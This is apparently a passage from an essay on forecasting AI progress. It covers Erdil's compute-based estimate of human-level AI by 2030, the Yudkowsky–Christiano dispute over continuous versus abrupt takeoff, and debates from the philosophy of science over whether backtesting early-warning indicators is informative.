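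Erdil concludes that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to forecast the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor way to forecast progress on tasks it can't do at all. Fully automated research involves both kinds of task. AI already writes much of the code, so a forecaster can extrapolate scores on programming tasks. But there is no trend to extrapolate for the parts of research that no system can yet do, and any one of them could hold up full automation.

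For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. He takes 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on the computation evolution could have used to find the brain's learning algorithm. People have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between current use and the upper limit, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil halves the 20% to account for uncertainty about the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher because developers can also trade one use of computation for another.

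This approach doesn't rely on findings from past AI jumps carrying over to unprecedented events. But its result comes mostly from the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which no backtest can check. It is also of little use for an alarm, because it spreads the probability over years without identifying a sign that the event is near.

### Continuous progress or sharp breaks

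Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, have long disputed whether an unprecedented event would have measurable precursors. Christiano expects mostly continuous progress. He predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main reason is that anyone who can build a powerful system could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would already have been valuable. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

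In Christiano's view, AI that speeds up research somewhat comes before AI that does all of it. He has described AI first doubling the whole field's productivity, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three months or so. If this is right, an indicator of research speed would give useful warning, although each stage would leave less time to react than the one before.

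Yudkowsky expects sharp breaks in the things people care about, even if some underlying quantity rises smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth is steady, but nobody knows beforehand which quantity to plot.

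Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile is even starker. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons (the multiplication factor), the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows by about as much. Someone who tracked only the power output would have had very little warning, but someone who measured the multiplication factor would have seen it approach 1. The example therefore supports looking for the right indicator as much as it supports doubting that one exists. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that physicists knew from theory what to measure, whereas AI researchers have no such theory.

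Yudkowsky and Christiano read the same record differently. Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo as a clear break built from familiar parts, though the size of the jump is disputed. Christiano isn't surprised that progress was fast once a large company spent heavily on a neglected problem, and he expects fewer such surprises when the whole industry is already spending as much as it can. GPT-3 also fits both views, since its loss stayed close to the power law while its score on four-digit addition rose abruptly. Christiano has said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and Yudkowsky has replied that such claims need to be on record beforehand. Each view is loose enough to fit the known cases, which is again the problem of accommodation.

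Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky points out that a modest change to the brains of chimpanzee-like ancestors led to language, science and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, so large gains remained available, whereas AI developers look for anything that makes their systems more useful. This is a good reason not to treat the human case as a forecast for AI. But developers could still find large gains that they have been looking for, as they did with reasoning models in 2024.

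In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded forecasts on one question, whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano first gave it less than 4%, then about 8% after looking through old papers. AI reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by roughly 2 to 1. That is weak evidence, and it concerns the speed of progress in one field more than its continuity. Stronger evidence would require many more such questions. By Christiano's calculation, if one forecaster gives 4% to each of eight events and another gives 12%, and none of the events happens, the result favours the lower forecasts by only 2 to 1.

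The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 fits Christiano's expectation that partial automation would speed up research before full automation arrived. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who accepts that there will be precursors but doubts that they will look important or last long.

### Whether failure is more informative than success

Karl Popper held that a theory earns credit only from risky predictions, which could have refuted it. Ronald Giere applied this to facts used to build a hypothesis, arguing that they can't support it because they could never have refuted it. Nearly everyone who designs an AI indicator knows which jumps it has to catch, so passing a backtest is easy and gives the indicator little support. There seems to be little reason to trust an indicator that fails despite this advantage.

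If all 200 rules from the discussion of hindsight are useless, there is an 80% chance that at least one has a perfect record on four jumps. If one of them is a good rule that catches 90% of jumps, the chance rises to 93%. Finding a perfect record therefore favours the presence of a good rule by only about 1.2 to 1. Finding no perfect record is stronger evidence, favouring the absence of a good rule by 2.9 to 1.

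A single rule chosen in advance can show the asymmetry too. If a good indicator has a hit rate of 90% and a useless one 38%, each hit favours the good indicator by 0.90 ÷ 0.38, or 2.4 to 1, and each miss favours the useless one by 0.62 ÷ 0.10, or 6.2 to 1, so one miss outweighs two hits. This assumes that a good indicator rarely misses. If a good one catches only 60% of jumps, a hit and a miss count about equally, at 1.6 to 1. Since the past jumps had such different causes, a realistic indicator's hit rate is probably closer to 60% than to 90%, which would make the asymmetry weak.

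Deborah Mayo also objects to Giere's argument. A claim about a class's average test score can be calculated from the pupils' results, but it could not fit those results if it were false. She thinks what matters is whether a test is severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would probably fail it. By this standard, passing a backtest can be informative if the analyst reports every rule tried and shows, for example with placebo dates, that useless rules seldom pass.

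Some predictions appear to fail because the data are bad. In 1919, astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two results agreed with it and a third did not, but they discarded the third because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends their decision, though others have questioned it. Ho and colleagues' rule may deserve similar leniency, since it missed the 2024 acceleration by far less than the uncertainty in its estimate. Excusing a miss this way requires independent evidence that the measurement was poor, because otherwise an analyst could explain away every miss.

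Likewise, an indicator that missed past jumps may still predict new ones. The share of AI research done by AI systems was practically zero before AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3, so it would fail a backtest on all three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still considers how much AI accelerates AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It suggests that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of the research. That threshold has no track record, but the indicator directly measures the new cause, which is the automation of research. The jumps of 2012 to 2020 had other causes, so rejecting the indicator would require an argument about how automated research would develop.
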